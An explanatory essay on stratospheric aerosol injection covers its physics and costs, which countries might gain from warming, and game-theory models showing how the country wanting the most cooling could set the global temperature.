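# Unilateral Solar Geoengineering and the Incentive Problem

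## How solar geoengineering works and why it is hard to share

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting some sunlight away from Earth to lower temperatures. Scientists also call it solar radiation modification or solar radiation management, both shortened to SRM. The most studied and best understood form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would keep a layer of tiny reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Other proposals include brightening ocean clouds with sea salt and putting mirrors in space, but most of the political argument concerns SAI. No country had deployed SAI at scale by early December 2026.

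Interest in solar geoengineering has grown because emissions cuts are behind schedule. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to hold warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C. *Solar Radiation Management*, an October 2026 memo from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, cites a United Nations forecast that warming will pass 1.5°C in the coming years and could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. SAI could lower the temperature much sooner than emissions cuts could, but it would do so for every country, including those that prefer the current temperature.

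### How the cooling works

Earth already reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, and SAI would raise that share slightly. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, describes the process. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. Over roughly a month, the gas would turn into fine droplets of sulfuric acid, which would scatter some incoming sunlight back to space. Winds would spread the droplets from a single release point across the hemisphere where the gas was released within a few months. Few would cross into the other hemisphere unless the release was near the equator.

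The stratosphere suits the purpose because it is dry. Lower down, rain washes particles out within days or weeks. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, an explainer from a news and information site on the subject, gives a lifetime of one to two years for particles released at around 20 km in the tropics or subtropics. After that the layer thins out, so aircraft have to keep releasing more particles to maintain it.

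Studies that compare several climate models suggest that cooling the planet by 1°C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, according to the Royal Society. The range is wide because the models simulate the droplets' growth and movement differently. When researchers gave five models the same dose of 20 million tonnes a year, the change in Earth's energy balance ranged from 0.8 to 2 watts per square metre. For comparison, the carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times traps about 2.3 watts per square metre. At high doses, each extra tonne cools less because the droplets clump into larger ones, which reflect less light for their weight and fall faster. A government that started a programme could therefore be fairly confident of cooling the planet but could predict the amount only roughly.

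The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 was a natural version of solar geoengineering. It threw 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by the middle of 1992 the planet had cooled by 0.3 to 0.5°C, according to the Royal Society. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin 2026), written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives a slightly wider range of 0.2 to 0.6°C. The cooling faded over a few years as the droplets formed from the gas fell out of the stratosphere.

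Pinatubo cooled the planet by half a degree at most, even though it released about as much sulfur as would be needed each year, according to models, for a full degree of cooling. The main reason is that the ocean takes years to cool, even at its surface. The effect of a single eruption fades before the ocean has fully responded, whereas a layer that aircraft renewed every year would keep lowering the temperature. Pinatubo is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works, but we can't rely on it to predict the effects of decades of injections.

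Global temperatures could start to fall within months of a planetary-scale deployment, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles from the think tank Carnegie Europe. Proving that the deployment caused the cooling would take longer, because temperatures naturally vary a lot from year to year. In any one region, it might take decades to detect the effect confidently.

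### What it leaves unchanged

SAI would reflect sunlight but would not remove carbon dioxide from the air. The gas would continue to make the sea more acidic, which harms marine life whatever the air temperature. The Royal Society estimates that about 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide emitted today leaves the atmosphere within 20 years and a further 20 per cent within a century, while 20 per cent remains after a thousand years. Because the particles last only a year or two, injections would have to be repeated for as long as the warming needed to be masked. How long that was would depend on how fast the world cut emissions and learned to remove carbon from the air, which nobody could know at the start. If the injections stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high, the masked warming would return rapidly, an event known as termination shock.

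The mismatch is clearest in rainfall. Greenhouse gases warm the planet mainly by trapping outgoing heat, while SAI cools it by dimming the sunlight that drives evaporation. So for each degree of cooling, SAI reduces average global rainfall more than cutting greenhouse gases would. A programme could aim to restore an earlier temperature or an earlier level of rainfall, but it could not restore both.

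Regional effects are less certain and matter more to governments. In some places, Lazard notes, models disagree even on whether SAI would make the climate wetter or drier. These effects depend heavily on where aircraft release the particles. Particles in only one hemisphere cool that half of the planet, which shifts the tropical rain belt toward the warmer half. Through this shift, eruptions in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In models, injecting similar amounts on both sides of the equator, for instance at around 30° north and south, avoids most of the shift.

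Countries can therefore disagree about at least two things, the amount of cooling and the placement of the particles, and they cannot make these choices separately. Aiming the injections at the Arctic would cool the Arctic more than other places, but Ocean Visions' *State of Approach*, a technical review by an ocean-climate organisation, finds that the effects cannot be confined to one region. Particles would also drift over a country that had closed its airspace to the aircraft, as Centre for Future Generations' *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?*, a briefing from a European think tank, points out.

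Most of the modelling studies behind the Royal Society's more reassuring findings (less sea-level rise, less extreme rain, fewer wildfires) assume a programme that scientists design carefully, that both hemispheres share and that many governments agree to sustain for decades. A single country acting in its own interest might or might not follow the same design, and the evidence on what would happen if it didn't is thinner and more worrying.

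### The position in late 2026

Large-scale SAI remained hypothetical at the end of 2026. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, Lawfare, 3 December 2026) still treats whether to use the technology as an open question. The high-altitude fleet that a global programme needs does not exist, and the Centre for Future Generations estimates that building one would take 10 to 20 years.

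Outdoor releases so far have been tiny. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", has been launching balloons filled with sulfur dioxide since 2022. Poulin reports that in 2025 the company told the US Environmental Protection Agency it had released about 0.1 tons in total. That is around a hundred-millionth of the amount needed for one year of 1°C cooling. Stardust Solutions, a better-funded US-Israeli start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, but Poulin found it unclear whether any had taken place or would.

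The field has become more open about its ambitions. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that was becoming more public but was still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Governments have not reached agreement either. Countries have brought two resolutions on SRM to the United Nations Environment Assembly and adopted neither.

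### What it would cost

Recent estimates of the direct cost (aircraft, fuel, material and people) are mostly in the tens of billions of dollars a year for each degree of cooling. The Royal Society puts it at "a few tens" of billions, including development. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020), one of the more detailed engineering studies, gives about $18 billion a year per degree of warming avoided, in 2020 dollars. The Centre for Future Generations estimates €10 to 20 billion a year for a large programme. These assessments rely on much the same few engineering papers, so their figures are not independent.

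A much lower figure, $2 to 2.5 billion a year, comes from a study that Gernot Wagner co-wrote and discusses in Physics World's *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work*. It is an average over the first 15 years of a hypothetical programme, not the cost of one degree of cooling.

Cutting emissions costs far more. Even at an optimistic average of $50 a tonne, eliminating all of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, some 51 billion tonnes a year, would cost roughly $2.5 trillion a year. That is well over a hundred times the $18 billion estimate for a degree of cooling from SAI. Cutting emissions removes the cause of further warming and ocean acidification, while SAI cools the planet only as long as the payments continue. But the size of the cost gap matters a good deal to a single government's incentives.

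### Too little of one, too much of the other

Economists call a stable climate a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one country can benefit from it without leaving less for others. People are tempted to become free riders on public goods, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation can be. Ten identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 4 units and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1 unit. Each cut is worth making for the group because it produces a total benefit of 10 at a cost of 4. The table shows one country's payoff, depending on what the other nine do.

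| This country's choice | The other nine do nothing | The other nine all cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 1 − 4 = −3 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 9 |

Doing nothing leaves a country 3 units better off in either column. If all ten countries reason this way, none cuts and each ends up with 0, although each would have had 6 if all had cut. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A country that cut alone would fall from 0 to −3. If all ten countries cut, that is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could go from 6 to 9 by stopping.

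The example is exaggerated. Governments do cut emissions, partly because cleaner air and cheap solar power benefit their own countries, and partly because they make agreements and care about their reputations. But the example still shows why the world as a whole cuts less than would be good for it.

If the same ten countries consider cooling instead, and the provider's cost is 0.5 rather than 4, with the same benefit of 1 to each country, then a country that acts alone gains 0.5. It needs neither a treaty nor anyone else's money. The other nine may still ride free, but that no longer prevents the cooling. In dollars, a government that expected a degree of warming to cost its own economy $100 billion a year would come out well ahead by paying the whole $18 billion itself. It could not prevent that warming through emissions cuts at any price, because it controls only its own emissions.

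That would be good news if every country wanted the same temperature, but cooling can benefit one country and harm others. Suppose the cooling is worth 1 to the country that provides it and does 0.2 of harm to each of the other nine. The provider still gains 0.5 after paying for it, but the others lose a total of 1.8, leaving the group 1.3 worse off. Countries cut emissions too little because each bears the cost of its own cuts while others share the benefit. A country may supply too much cooling because it costs little to provide and much of the harm can fall on others. The country that wants the most cooling, which economists call the free driver, could then set the temperature for all.

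How much harm SAI might do in other countries is uncertain, and the estimates hardly narrow the range. Bronsther and Xu (2025), in *The social costs of solar radiation management*, put its total side-effects at between $0 and $809 billion a year. Engineering costs would be close to the full cost of SAI at the low end of that range, but only a small fraction of it at the high end. A government acting alone would have reason to count only the damage within its own borders.

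## Which countries would gain from warming

The free-driver problem depends on countries wanting different temperatures. If warming hurt every country, governments could still argue over rainfall and who should pay, but none would have much reason to want a hotter planet. Economists studying the problem often assume that some cold countries, usually Russia and Canada, would have reason to want one, and much of the evidence for that assumption comes from one curve.

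### A curve that peaks at 13°C

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, compared temperature with economic growth in 166 countries between 1960 and 2010. They compared each country's unusually warm years with its unusually cool ones, because hot and cold countries also differ in history, institutions and much else. They also controlled for each country's long-run growth trend, rainfall, and any shock that hit the whole world in the same year.

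The remaining relationship between temperature and growth was hill-shaped, peaking at an annual average of about 13°C. A warm year raised growth in countries colder than that and lowered it in hotter ones, and the hotter the country, the greater the loss. The curve was nearly the same before and after 1990, so decades of new technology had apparently done little to protect economies from heat.

A simplified model shows which countries would gain from warming. Suppose every country warms by 3°C, and a country's loss, in arbitrary units, is the square of the difference between its temperature and 13°C.

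| Average temperature at the start | Loss before warming | Loss after warming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 64 | 25 | Gains 39 |
| 12°C | 1 | 4 | Loses 3 |
| 25°C | 144 | 225 | Loses 81 |

Burke and colleagues used their own curve to project incomes to 2100, assuming emissions keep rising all century. In their main estimate, 77 per cent of countries end up poorer than they would have been without climate change, and world output is 23 per cent lower. Average income in the poorest 40 per cent of countries is 75 per cent lower, while the richest fifth, which are mostly cooler, gain slightly.

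The effects are so large because they compound. An economy that grows by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent is about a third smaller after 80 years. In these estimates, gains in cold countries compound too, but it is far from certain that they would in reality. A warm year might raise output only briefly, leaving the economy no larger than it would otherwise have been, or even smaller. When Burke and colleagues allowed for delayed effects, the harm in hot countries remained, but cold countries gained less and could also suffer large losses. The evidence that warming harms hot countries is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it benefits cold ones.

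### The cost of one more tonne

The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A national version counts only the harm inside one country, and a negative figure means that the country gains. The first national estimates, published in 2018, combined projections of population and income with climate model simulations of how much an extra pulse of carbon dioxide would warm each country. They then used the Burke curve to convert that warming into lost or gained income.

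In the main version, India had the highest cost at $86 a tonne, followed by the United States at $48 and Saudi Arabia at $47. The world total was $417, with a likely range of $177 to $805. Northern Europe, Canada and the former Soviet Union had negative costs, meaning they would gain from warming. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other* reported that Russia's benefit was short-term and did not account for damage to Arctic ecosystems or sea level rise.

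These gains depended on using the curve without its delayed effects. When those effects were included, every country had a positive cost, and Russia, Canada, Germany and France went from gaining to having some of the highest costs. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, argue that the underlying model is misspecified and that it overstates the harm in hot countries and understates it in cold ones. If they are right, the curve overstates how well off the supposed winners would be.

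Their own global figure is only $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide, mainly because they assume that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer. Their method is not much help in identifying which countries would gain from warming, because it scales a single global damage curve to each country by income and does not separately estimate the effects of warming on cold places.

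Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, used a more detailed model that adds up effects on farming, heating, cooling, water, disease, storms and sea level in 198 countries. Northern Europe and Greenland still gain, through lower heating bills and more farming. Russia loses $1.80 for every tonne emitted, more than any other large economy except China, mainly because its water resources dry up. India gains because extra carbon dioxide helps its crops grow, which more than offsets the other damage.

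The Russian and Indian figures reverse the usual account, but they are not very reliable. The model takes damage estimates for 16 world regions and divides them among the countries in each region, using income, coastline and similar data. Assuming a stronger aversion to risk and inequality cuts Russia's loss to $0.60.

India's result also shows why gaining from emissions is different from gaining from warming. Solar geoengineering would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so India could in principle keep the benefit to its crops while avoiding some of the heat. A negative social cost of carbon would therefore not give India a reason to oppose cooling. Russia's position is less clear, because if its main problem is dry rivers and reservoirs, cooling that also reduced rainfall might not solve it.

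### What local temperatures leave out

All estimates based on the Burke curve leave out any harm that a hotter planet does everywhere at once, because they remove whatever happens to every country in the same year. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, set out to measure this harm by tracking national economies after years in which the average temperature of the whole planet, oceans included, was unexpectedly high.

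In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a 1°C jump in global temperature lowers world output per person by 14 per cent after six years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 22 per cent. A permanent rise of 1°C lowers it by more than 20 per cent. Applying the same method to each country's own temperature gives a permanent loss of only about 3 per cent.

Extreme weather seems to explain much of the gap. A country's temperature in a given year is a poor predictor of its storms and downpours, because these depend on the oceans and on moisture in the wider atmosphere. Extreme heat, drought, rain and wind are more common in years when the planet as a whole is warm, and Bilal and Känzig attribute about half of the economic damage to these extremes.

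Almost every region loses from warming. The worst losses, close to 20 per cent at their peak, are in hot regions such as Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Europe and North America lose about 10 per cent, though that estimate is imprecise. There are no separate figures for Russia or Canada.

The global approach also has weaknesses. The planet has only one average temperature each year, so the data contain few independent events, and some other global change could explain the pattern. Bilal and Känzig found much the same result after accounting for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and again in a smaller set of countries going back to 1860. But the temperature jumps they observed were far smaller than 1°C, so their headline figures assume that damage grows in proportion to the size of the jump. Their paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. Owen and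 Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, describe it as a challenge to the conventional way of estimating climate risk.

Even if the true effect is much smaller, a cold country could gain from its own milder weather and still lose from the warming of the planet as a whole. Countries appear to gain from warming mainly in estimates that use the immediate effect of local temperature. Some models that add up effects sector by sector also show gains, but Hwang and Tol's version no longer shows one for Russia.

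### Russia and Canada

Russia has things to gain from warming. *Turning the Global Thermostat* (Rickels, Quaas and colleagues, 2018) mentions easier access to resources, new transport routes and better farming conditions as expected benefits for cold countries. Milder winters would cut Russian heating bills, and a longer growing season would let farmers plant further north. Less sea ice would keep the shipping route along Siberia's coast open for more of the year, which would shorten some voyages between Europe and East Asia.

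Warming also harms Russia. Permafrost lies under more than half of the country, and as it thaws, it weakens the foundations of buildings, roads and pipelines. Hotter, drier summers make forest fires more likely. Farming could improve in the north, but the south, where Russia grows much of its grain, could face drought. Much of the newly warm land also has poor soil and few roads.

Trade could matter as much to Russia as anything that happens inside the country. Rickels and colleagues note that in models that look only at a country's own climate, Russia and Canada would keep gaining from warming even when few serious trading partners were left. But Russia exports oil, gas, metals and grain, and it needs customers who can pay. If heat and storms made China, India and Europe poorer, Russia would lose sales even if Siberia's climate became milder.

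The balance also changes over time. In Hwang and Tol's model, warming tends to bring relatively large benefits in farming and energy use until the middle of the century, and damage increases later. A government planning for the next 20 years could therefore expect a gain, while one planning for 2100 would expect a loss. A government might also value an open Arctic coast for military or political reasons that estimates of national income leave out. Temporary gains for Russia and lasting gains for some industries are plausible, but the case for a lasting national gain is weak.

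Canada is similar in most respects. It too has permafrost, burning forests and northern land that might become easier to farm, and its estimated gain also disappears once the calculation includes delayed effects. Its trade is more concentrated, with most of its exports going to the United States, which loses from warming in nearly all of these estimates. If the United States became poorer, Canada would find it hard to prosper.

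### Gaining, wanting more and paying to resist

A country that has gained from warming may not want more of it. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) gives an example of two countries that both do best at an average temperature of 13°C. Before climate change, the first is at 16°C and the second at 10°C. After both warm by 3°C, the first is at 19°C and would like 6°C of cooling, while the second is at 13°C and would like neither cooling nor further warming.

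The second country has gained from past warming, but further warming would hurt it, so it has no reason to heat the planet. It has a reason to oppose cooling, but a weak one at first. Under the squared-distance rule used in the table above, the first degree of cooling would do it 1 unit of harm, the second 3 and the third 5, while the first degree would benefit the hotter country by 11 units. The colder country's government might complain about a small programme but spend money to stop it only if the cooling went much further.

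A country's willingness to resist also depends on how much money it would have to spend and how badly its relations with other countries would suffer. So far, estimated gains from warming have not predicted climate policy well. Canada and the countries of northern Europe have backed international emissions cuts, although the 2018 estimates showed that they would gain from each extra tonne emitted.

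A country that expects no benefit from warming can also oppose cooling, probably most importantly because of rainfall. In Rickels and colleagues' climate model, solar geoengineering reduced rainfall in about 71 per cent of the grid squares they studied and increased it in the rest. Lazard notes that nobody can precisely predict the effect of solar geoengineering on monsoons. A hot country that depends on a monsoon might therefore prefer the extra heat it expects to an unpredictable change in rainfall.

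Countries will also have paid to adapt. By the time anyone started a large programme, farmers might have switched crops, cities rebuilt their drainage, and shipping companies invested in ice-free Arctic ports. Returning to the old climate would waste some of that spending, even where the old climate was just as good. A fast return would be worse, because people would have less time to adjust.

Even a government that accepted the temperature a rival proposed might not trust the rival to keep to it. Once the particles were masking a lot of warming, whoever ran the aircraft could change the amount released or threaten to stop. Better climate models would do little to resolve that distrust.

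### How much cooling each country would choose

In a 2018 working paper, Rickels and colleagues tried to work out how much cooling each country would want. They used a climate model to estimate how solar geoengineering would change temperature and rainfall in small grid squares covering the world's land. They combined these estimates with data on economic output in each square, which was highest at about 14°C, and with projections of how fast each economy would grow in a warming climate. They could then calculate whether a little more cooling would raise or lower each country's income.

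The benchmark is the "efficient" amount of cooling, which maximises the world's total income after paying for the cooling. The study compares 179 countries with this benchmark in two future years, assuming that emissions keep rising and that no cooling has taken place before.

| Countries that would | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Lose from any cooling at all | 47 | 42 |
| Want some cooling, but less than the efficient amount | 6 | 7 |
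| Want more than the efficient amount, if others paid | 126 | 130 |

Most countries want more cooling than the efficient amount. The calculation measures gains and losses in dollars, so large, rich economies in cool places lower the efficient amount. India and Brazil want a lot of cooling in both years, while Russia and Canada want none. The efficient amount would raise India's income in 2050 by about 15 per cent and cut Canada's by about 30 per cent.

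Countries near the top of the curve can switch from gaining from warming to losing from it as temperatures rise. For the United States, the efficient amount of geoengineering is too much in 2050 but about right in 2060, after another decade of warming. Its preferences strongly affect the total because its economy is so large, and a degree or so of warming either way can change them.

Counting dollars also perversely gives less weight to the people who most need relief as warming damages their economies. The efficient amount of geoengineering is largest for a programme that starts in 2050 and falls to zero for one that starts in 2080 or later. By then, warming has held back the hot countries' economies so much that their preferences carry little weight.

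*Who turns the global thermostat and by how much?* (Rickels, Quaas and colleagues, 2020) looks at 2050 under several projections of economic growth. The efficient amount of solar geoengineering depends more on these projections than on how climate change affects each region. If today's hot, poor countries grow quickly, their preference for cooling counts for more. Geoengineering's effect on rainfall also prevents the world from reaching the temperature that would otherwise be best.

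These studies are better at sorting countries into groups than at measuring the strength of each country's preferences. The working paper relies on a single climate model, leaves out storms, sea-level rise and trade, and describes some of its estimated income changes as implausibly large. It suggests that trade would bring countries' preferences closer together, since few would want to harm the economies that buy their exports.

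Estimates of how much cooling each country would want depend on which climate is assumed to be ideal for it. Earlier studies assumed that every country did best in today's climate, and they found only small differences between countries. The newer approach assumes that every country does best at 13 or 14°C, which makes the differences very large. Taken literally, it implies that a country averaging 25°C would want about 12°C of cooling, an amount nobody proposes. People build their houses, farms and habits around the climate they have, so the truth is probably closer to the older assumption. Governments would still be unlikely to all choose the same temperature, because some places are already uncomfortably hot and others are not.

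### What governments have said and done

Few governments have explained in any detail how much cooling they would accept, so a country's estimated interests may not match its policy. Lazard's November 2026 collection infers national positions from public information and describes states' interests and strategies as unformed but changing quickly.

Russia's record suggests it is not simply opposed to cooling. In 2009 a team led by the Russian climatologist Yuri Izrael published results from a small outdoor test of how well aerosols released near the ground blocked sunlight. Such research does not show whether Moscow would accept a global programme.

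China has done more to increase rainfall than to reduce sunlight. Its Sky River project aims to increase rainfall over Chinese territory. In a July 2025 primer for European policymakers, the Carnegie Endowment reports that the project's size has already raised concerns about who may use moisture in a shared atmosphere. Rainmaking is normally distinct from solar geoengineering because its effects are local and brief. But Sky River suggests that neighbours may object to large-scale weather changes before anyone has proved harm.

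India has the clearest economic motive for cooling in most of the estimates, but it has not declared a plan to deploy geoengineering, and its dependence on the monsoon is a strong reason for caution. The Gulf states also have mixed interests. They are already very hot, and Agarwala and Tol expect climate change to do them unusually large damage, partly because much of their economic activity is near the coast. They also earn much of their income from oil and gas, so cooling could both protect them from heat and ease the pressure on fossil fuels. The United Arab Emirates has seeded clouds for years, but its purpose is to produce rain.

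The European Union has been cautious about solar geoengineering, even though some of its northern members might benefit from warming. Its 2023 policy paper on climate and security called for a closer look at the risks of deployment. A government could worry about the possible effects of cooling and who would govern it, whatever temperature it preferred.

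## Why the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature

Economists worked out the free-driver problem in stages over about 20 years, starting from a much more hopeful idea.

### From sharing the bill to choosing the amount

Schelling (1996), in *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, argued that geoengineering might greatly simplify climate policy. Cutting emissions depends on the behaviour of whole populations, so it takes regulations and incentives in many countries. Putting particles in the stratosphere would only require governments to decide what to do, how much to do and who should pay. Schelling saw this as a problem of sharing costs, which governments already knew how to handle.

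Barrett (2008) pointed out in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* that governments might not need to share the cost. Let C be the cost of a cooling project and B1 the gain to the country that benefits most. If B1 is greater than C, that country would rather pay for the whole project than go without it, so a world with no cooling is not a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose three countries would gain $30 billion, $12 billion and $5 billion a year from the project. If it costs $18 billion, the country with the largest gain pays for it alone. If it costs $10 billion, two countries would each be willing to pay, but each would prefer that the other did. One of them will act, but the theory doesn't determine which. If it costs $40 billion, the two countries with the most to gain could still split the bill and come out ahead, but doing nothing is now also an equilibrium because no country would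 pay alone.

Barrett roughly compared one estimate of United States losses from climate change, about $2.5 billion a year, with estimates of the cost of cooling, which ranged from $1 billion to $8 billion. The country would gain by acting alone only if the lower cost estimates were right. The case for acting alone is stronger now because many estimates of climate damage have risen far more than estimates of the cost of cooling.

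Barrett concluded that the main problem was governance, not free riding. Someone would have an incentive to cool the planet, and the world had no agreed way of deciding whether they should. He also asked whether countries that gained from warming might respond by warming the planet themselves. But his model has a single project that either goes ahead or doesn't, so countries gain different amounts from it but don't disagree about its size.

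### Weitzman's free driver

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) made the size of the programme the central question. He coined the term "free driver" and called solar geoengineering a "gob", meaning something that can be good or bad depending on who receives it and how much they get.

In Weitzman's model, cooling is free and nobody can undo it. Suppose three countries of equal size want 1°C, 2°C and 3°C of cooling. If the total so far is 2°C, the country that wants 3°C will add another degree, and the other two can't remove it. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore 3°C, and it would be the same if the other two wanted no cooling at all.

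The harm this does depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. Weitzman expected too much cooling to be more dangerous and proposed, "somewhat arbitrarily", counting it three times as heavily. The table shows the three countries' combined losses. Each country loses 1 unit for every degree of cooling too little, and either 3 units or 1 for every degree too much.

| Cooling | Total loss if too much is three times as bad | Total loss if both are equally bad |
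|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 1°C | 3 | 3 |
| 2°C | 4 | 2 |
| 3°C (the free driver's choice) | 9 | 3 |

With Weitzman's weights, the free driver leaves the world worse off than no cooling would. With equal weights, 3°C of cooling is more than the best amount but much better than none. The model therefore gives firm reason to expect too much cooling, but not to expect that no cooling would be better. Weitzman acknowledged this in a footnote. As a remedy, he proposed a voting rule that would make cooling hard to increase and easy to reduce.

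Weitzman's model assumes that nobody can undo the cooling. If every country could freely reverse what the others did, the model would have no settled outcome. Weitzman thought counter-geoengineering would be difficult enough to leave out.

### Different goals and different mistakes

In Weitzman's model, each country knows how much cooling suits it, and the free driver gets exactly the amount it wanted. Weitzman calls too much and too little cooling two types of error, a term he borrowed from statistics, but no country in the model is mistaken.

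The free-driver problem is easy to confuse with the unilateralist's curse, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. In the unilateralist's curse, several actors share a goal and any one can act alone, but they judge the consequences differently. The most optimistic actor acts first, and it is likely to be too optimistic.

Suppose ten governments all want what is best for the world, and a proposed cooling programme would do more harm than good. Each government studies the proposal independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. If the programme needed the approval of six governments, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

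Real governments would read much of the same research, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, the risk would be 10 per cent rather than 65 per cent.

Governments that share a goal can protect themselves from mistakes by comparing evidence, because a government that discovers its mistake no longer wants to act. Better evidence would not stop a free driver, which could correctly predict all the harm to its neighbours and cool the planet anyway. A free driver could also overestimate how much cooling it needed, and the low cost would let it impose that mistake on everyone else.

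### When cooling costs something

Cooling is cheap but not free, and its cost might lead a free driver to cool less. Heyen and colleagues included this cost in the game they used to study counter-geoengineering. They began with a version simple enough to solve by hand, in which countries can only cool.

Two countries, A and B, decide at the same time how much to change the global temperature. A's contribution is gA and B's is gB, both in degrees, with cooling as a negative number. The total change is

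T = gA + gB

Country i (either A or B) would like the temperature to change by Ti. Its payoff is

−(b/2)(Ti − T)² − (c/2)gi²

The first part of a country's payoff is the harm from missing its preferred temperature, scaled by b. Being two degrees away is four times as bad as being one degree away. The second part is the cost of the country's own cooling, which depends on c and rises with the square of the amount of cooling, so each extra bit costs more than the last. Both countries experience the same temperature, but each pays only for its own cooling. Payoffs are never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

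To find A's best choice, hold B's contribution fixed. A should keep cooling until the benefit of a tiny bit more just equals its cost, which happens when

b(TA − gA − gB) = c × gA

Writing θ for b/c and rearranging gives A's best response:

gA = θ/(θ + 1) × (TA − gB)

Country A closes a fixed share of the gap between the temperature change it wants and the change B is already making. If θ is 2, that share is two-thirds. B follows the same rule. Since neither country can warm the planet in this version of the model, a country that already finds the planet cool enough does nothing.

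Take b = 2 and c = 1, so θ is 2. A wants the planet 2.25°C cooler and B wants it 0.25°C warmer. B does no cooling, and A closes two-thirds of its gap by cooling 1.5°C. The payoffs are

A: −(−2.25 + 1.5)² − 0.5 × 1.5² = −1.69

B: −(0.25 + 1.5)² = −3.06

A has no reason to change its choice, because cooling by either 1.4°C or 1.6°C would lower its payoff to −1.70. B would like less cooling but has no way to get it. The table compares this equilibrium with no cooling and with the amount that gives the two countries the highest combined payoff if each does half the cooling.

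| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling | −5.06 | −0.06 | −5.12 |
| A cools by 1.5°C alone | −1.69 | −3.06 | −4.75 |
| Both cool, by 0.89°C in total | −1.95 | −1.40 | −3.35 |

The cost makes A stop 0.75°C short of the temperature it wants, but A still cools by far more than the 0.89°C that would be best for the pair. B was already almost exactly at the temperature it wanted, so the cooling leaves it worse off. A's gain is slightly larger than B's loss, so the combined payoff is a little better than with no cooling. A also does better alone than under the shared programme, so it would need some other reason to agree to it.

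### How far apart countries have to be

If the two countries wanted similar temperatures, both would cool, and each would leave part of the job to the other. That is ordinary free riding. The free driver appears once A's cooling, on its own, takes the planet to B's preferred temperature or past it. The turning point is where

TB = θ/(θ + 1) × TA

Let T̄ be the average of the two preferred changes, and measure disagreement as half the gap between them. Then TA is T̄ minus the disagreement, and TB is T̄ plus the disagreement. Substituting these into the equation gives the threshold:

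disagreement = −T̄/(2θ + 1)

In the worked example, T̄ is −1°C and θ is 2, so the threshold is 0.2°C, and the actual disagreement is 1.25°C. The next table keeps the same average and changes only the disagreement. The best total for the pair is 0.89°C in every row.

| Disagreement | A wants | B wants | A cools by | B cools by | Total cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 1.1°C cooler | 0.9°C cooler | 0.6°C | 0.2°C | 0.8°C |
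| 0.2°C | 1.2°C cooler | 0.8°C cooler | 0.8°C | 0 | 0.8°C |
| 0.3°C | 1.3°C cooler | 0.7°C cooler | 0.87°C | 0 | 0.87°C |
| 1.25°C | 2.25°C cooler | 0.25°C warmer | 1.5°C | 0 | 1.5°C |

When the disagreement is 0.3°C, B already thinks A is cooling too much, although total cooling is still slightly below the best amount for the pair. A overshoots that amount only when the disagreement exceeds about 0.33°C. So a country's complaint that a rival is cooling too much does not prove that the world has too much cooling.

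To estimate the threshold for the real world, Heyen and colleagues took b from Burke and colleagues' curve relating temperature to growth, and c from engineering estimates of the cost of SAI. This gave b = 17.95 and c = 8.35, both in billions of dollars per degree squared, so θ is about 2.15. They assumed an average preferred change of −2.1°C, which makes the threshold 2.1/5.3, or about 0.4°C.

The threshold is low because cooling is cheap enough for one country to produce most of what it wants by itself. With θ at 2.15, A acting alone produces 68 per cent of the cooling it wants. If A wants 2.5°C of cooling and B wants 1.7°C, A produces 1.7°C and B has no reason to add any. If their preferences were any further apart, A would produce more cooling than B wants.

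Actual disagreements could easily be larger than 0.4°C. Heyen and colleagues give an example of two countries that both do best at 13°C and disagree by 3°C. Assuming a shared ideal probably exaggerates the difference, but if each country's ideal were halfway between 13°C and its own pre-industrial temperature, they would still disagree by 1.5°C.

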